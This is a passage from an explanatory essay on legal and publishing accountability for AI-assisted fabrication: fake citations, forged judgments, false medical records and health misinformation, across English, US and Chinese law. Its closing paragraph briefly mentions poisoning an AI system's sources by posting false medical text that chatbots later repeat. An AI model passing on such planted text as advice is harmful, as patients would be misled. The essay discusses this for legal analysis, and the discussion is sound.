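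Many medical journals follow the recommendations of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, which do not allow AI tools to be authors. Authors must disclose how they used AI. Like the court rules, the recommendations do not ban AI tools, but they hold the people who use them responsible for the accuracy of the work and its references.

An editor can retract an article without proving fraud. Guidance from the Committee on Publication Ethics, an advisory body for journals, supports retraction when clear evidence shows that the findings are unreliable, whether through honest error or fabrication. *Cureus* retracted the paper that cited the invented disease bixonimania on the basis of lost confidence alone. One false reference in an otherwise sound study may call for a correction instead. But publishers had taken no action on nearly all the papers in the *Lancet* audit of fabricated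 references, so poor enforcement may be a bigger problem than a lack of rules.

An author's university or funder may investigate. Under US rules for federally funded health research, misconduct includes making up data or results intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, and excludes honest error. Invented patients would clearly count if an author presented them as real. Whether an invented reference counts as "data or results" is less certain, especially if the author accepted it from a chatbot.

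### Which offences cover deliberate deception

A person who submits a false medical record for money commits ordinary fraud. In England, the Fraud Act 2006 covers anyone who dishonestly makes a statement, knowing that it is or might be untrue, in order to gain something or cause a loss, and the maximum sentence is ten years. American federal law has an offence of health care fraud, with longer sentences if a patient suffers serious injury or dies. Neither law requires prosecutors to show that AI wrote the document, which helps them because evidence of AI use is often weaker than evidence that the person lied.

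Under English law, a document is a forgery only if it is false about its own origin, for example because it claims to come from a hospital that didn't issue it. A made-up judgment bearing a court's name would qualify if its maker intended someone to accept it as genuine and act on it. A lawyer's brief that cites a nonexistent case would not, because the lawyer did write or adopt the brief. A misleading health article published under its author's real name isn't a forgery either.

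In *Ayinde*, the High Court warned that deliberately placing false material before a court, intending to interfere with justice, may amount to perverting the course of justice, which carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. A forger who files a false judgment could therefore face that charge as well as charges for the forgery and the attempted fraud.

Laws on unlicensed practice apply to someone who poses as a doctor or lawyer or sells services that only a licensed professional may provide. They are harder to apply to a company that sells software. The US Federal Trade Commission used consumer protection law against DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer", and the company agreed to pay $193,000. The Commission objected that DoNotPay had never tested whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer, so it didn't have to decide whether a chatbot can practise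 law.

False health claims aimed at the general public are the hardest to fit into these categories. Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 makes it an offence to send a message one knows to be false, with the intention of causing non-trivial harm and without a reasonable excuse. Someone who sincerely believes that urine cures disease does not commit this offence by saying so. Fraud is the more suitable charge for a supplement seller who wants customers' money but does not intend to hurt them. In the United States, the Constitution protects many false statements, so prosecutors usually need more than a false statement, such as a sale.

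China is more willing to punish the publication of false information itself. Xinhua's *China highlights AI-related content in crackdown on online rumors targeting businesses* (2026) describes 14 police cases, several involving AI. Most of the people received administrative penalties, and one faced criminal charges. Global Times' *China’s MPS details 10 cases of AI-generated online rumors* (2026) covers ten more cases that the police published in November, including a fake video of a collapsing glass bridge. The examples in the two reports concern accidents and impersonation, not medical records or court documents. A law broad enough to cover every false post can also be used to punish honest mistakes and criticism, which is one reason other countries have been slower to adopt such laws.

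### Where intent and jurisdiction are hard to prove

Once somebody discovers the falsehood, intent should be easier to prove for false personal records than for false legal citations. A lawyer who cites an invented precedent can plausibly say that a chatbot made it up and that it looked real. A claimant who submits a discharge summary for an operation they never had can hardly say the same, because they know they never had it.

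American courts can treat people as knowing a fact if they believed it was very likely true and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. Judge Castel relied on similar reasoning in Mata. Prompts and chat records could provide direct evidence of knowledge, since they may show whether someone asked for a fake judgment or for genuine precedents. A provider may have kept these records, but a forger who runs an open model can delete them.

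Jurisdiction is a problem when the deceiver, the platform and the victim are in different countries. English courts can try many frauds if part of the offence took place in England, but police still have to identify the sender and obtain evidence or an arrest abroad. That effort may be disproportionate for a £30 supplement, even if thousands of people bought it. Regulators can act more quickly against a platform or payment company with a local office, which may stop the sales without punishing the person behind them.

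Existing offences may not cover poisoning an AI system's sources. Someone who posts false medical text on their own website hasn't broken into a computer, and may never communicate with the patient who later receives the advice from a chatbot. A prosecutor could try to prove fraud if the text promoted a product that its author sold. Without a financial motive or an identifiable victim, it is much less clear which offence would apply, and there seem to be no reported prosecutions.
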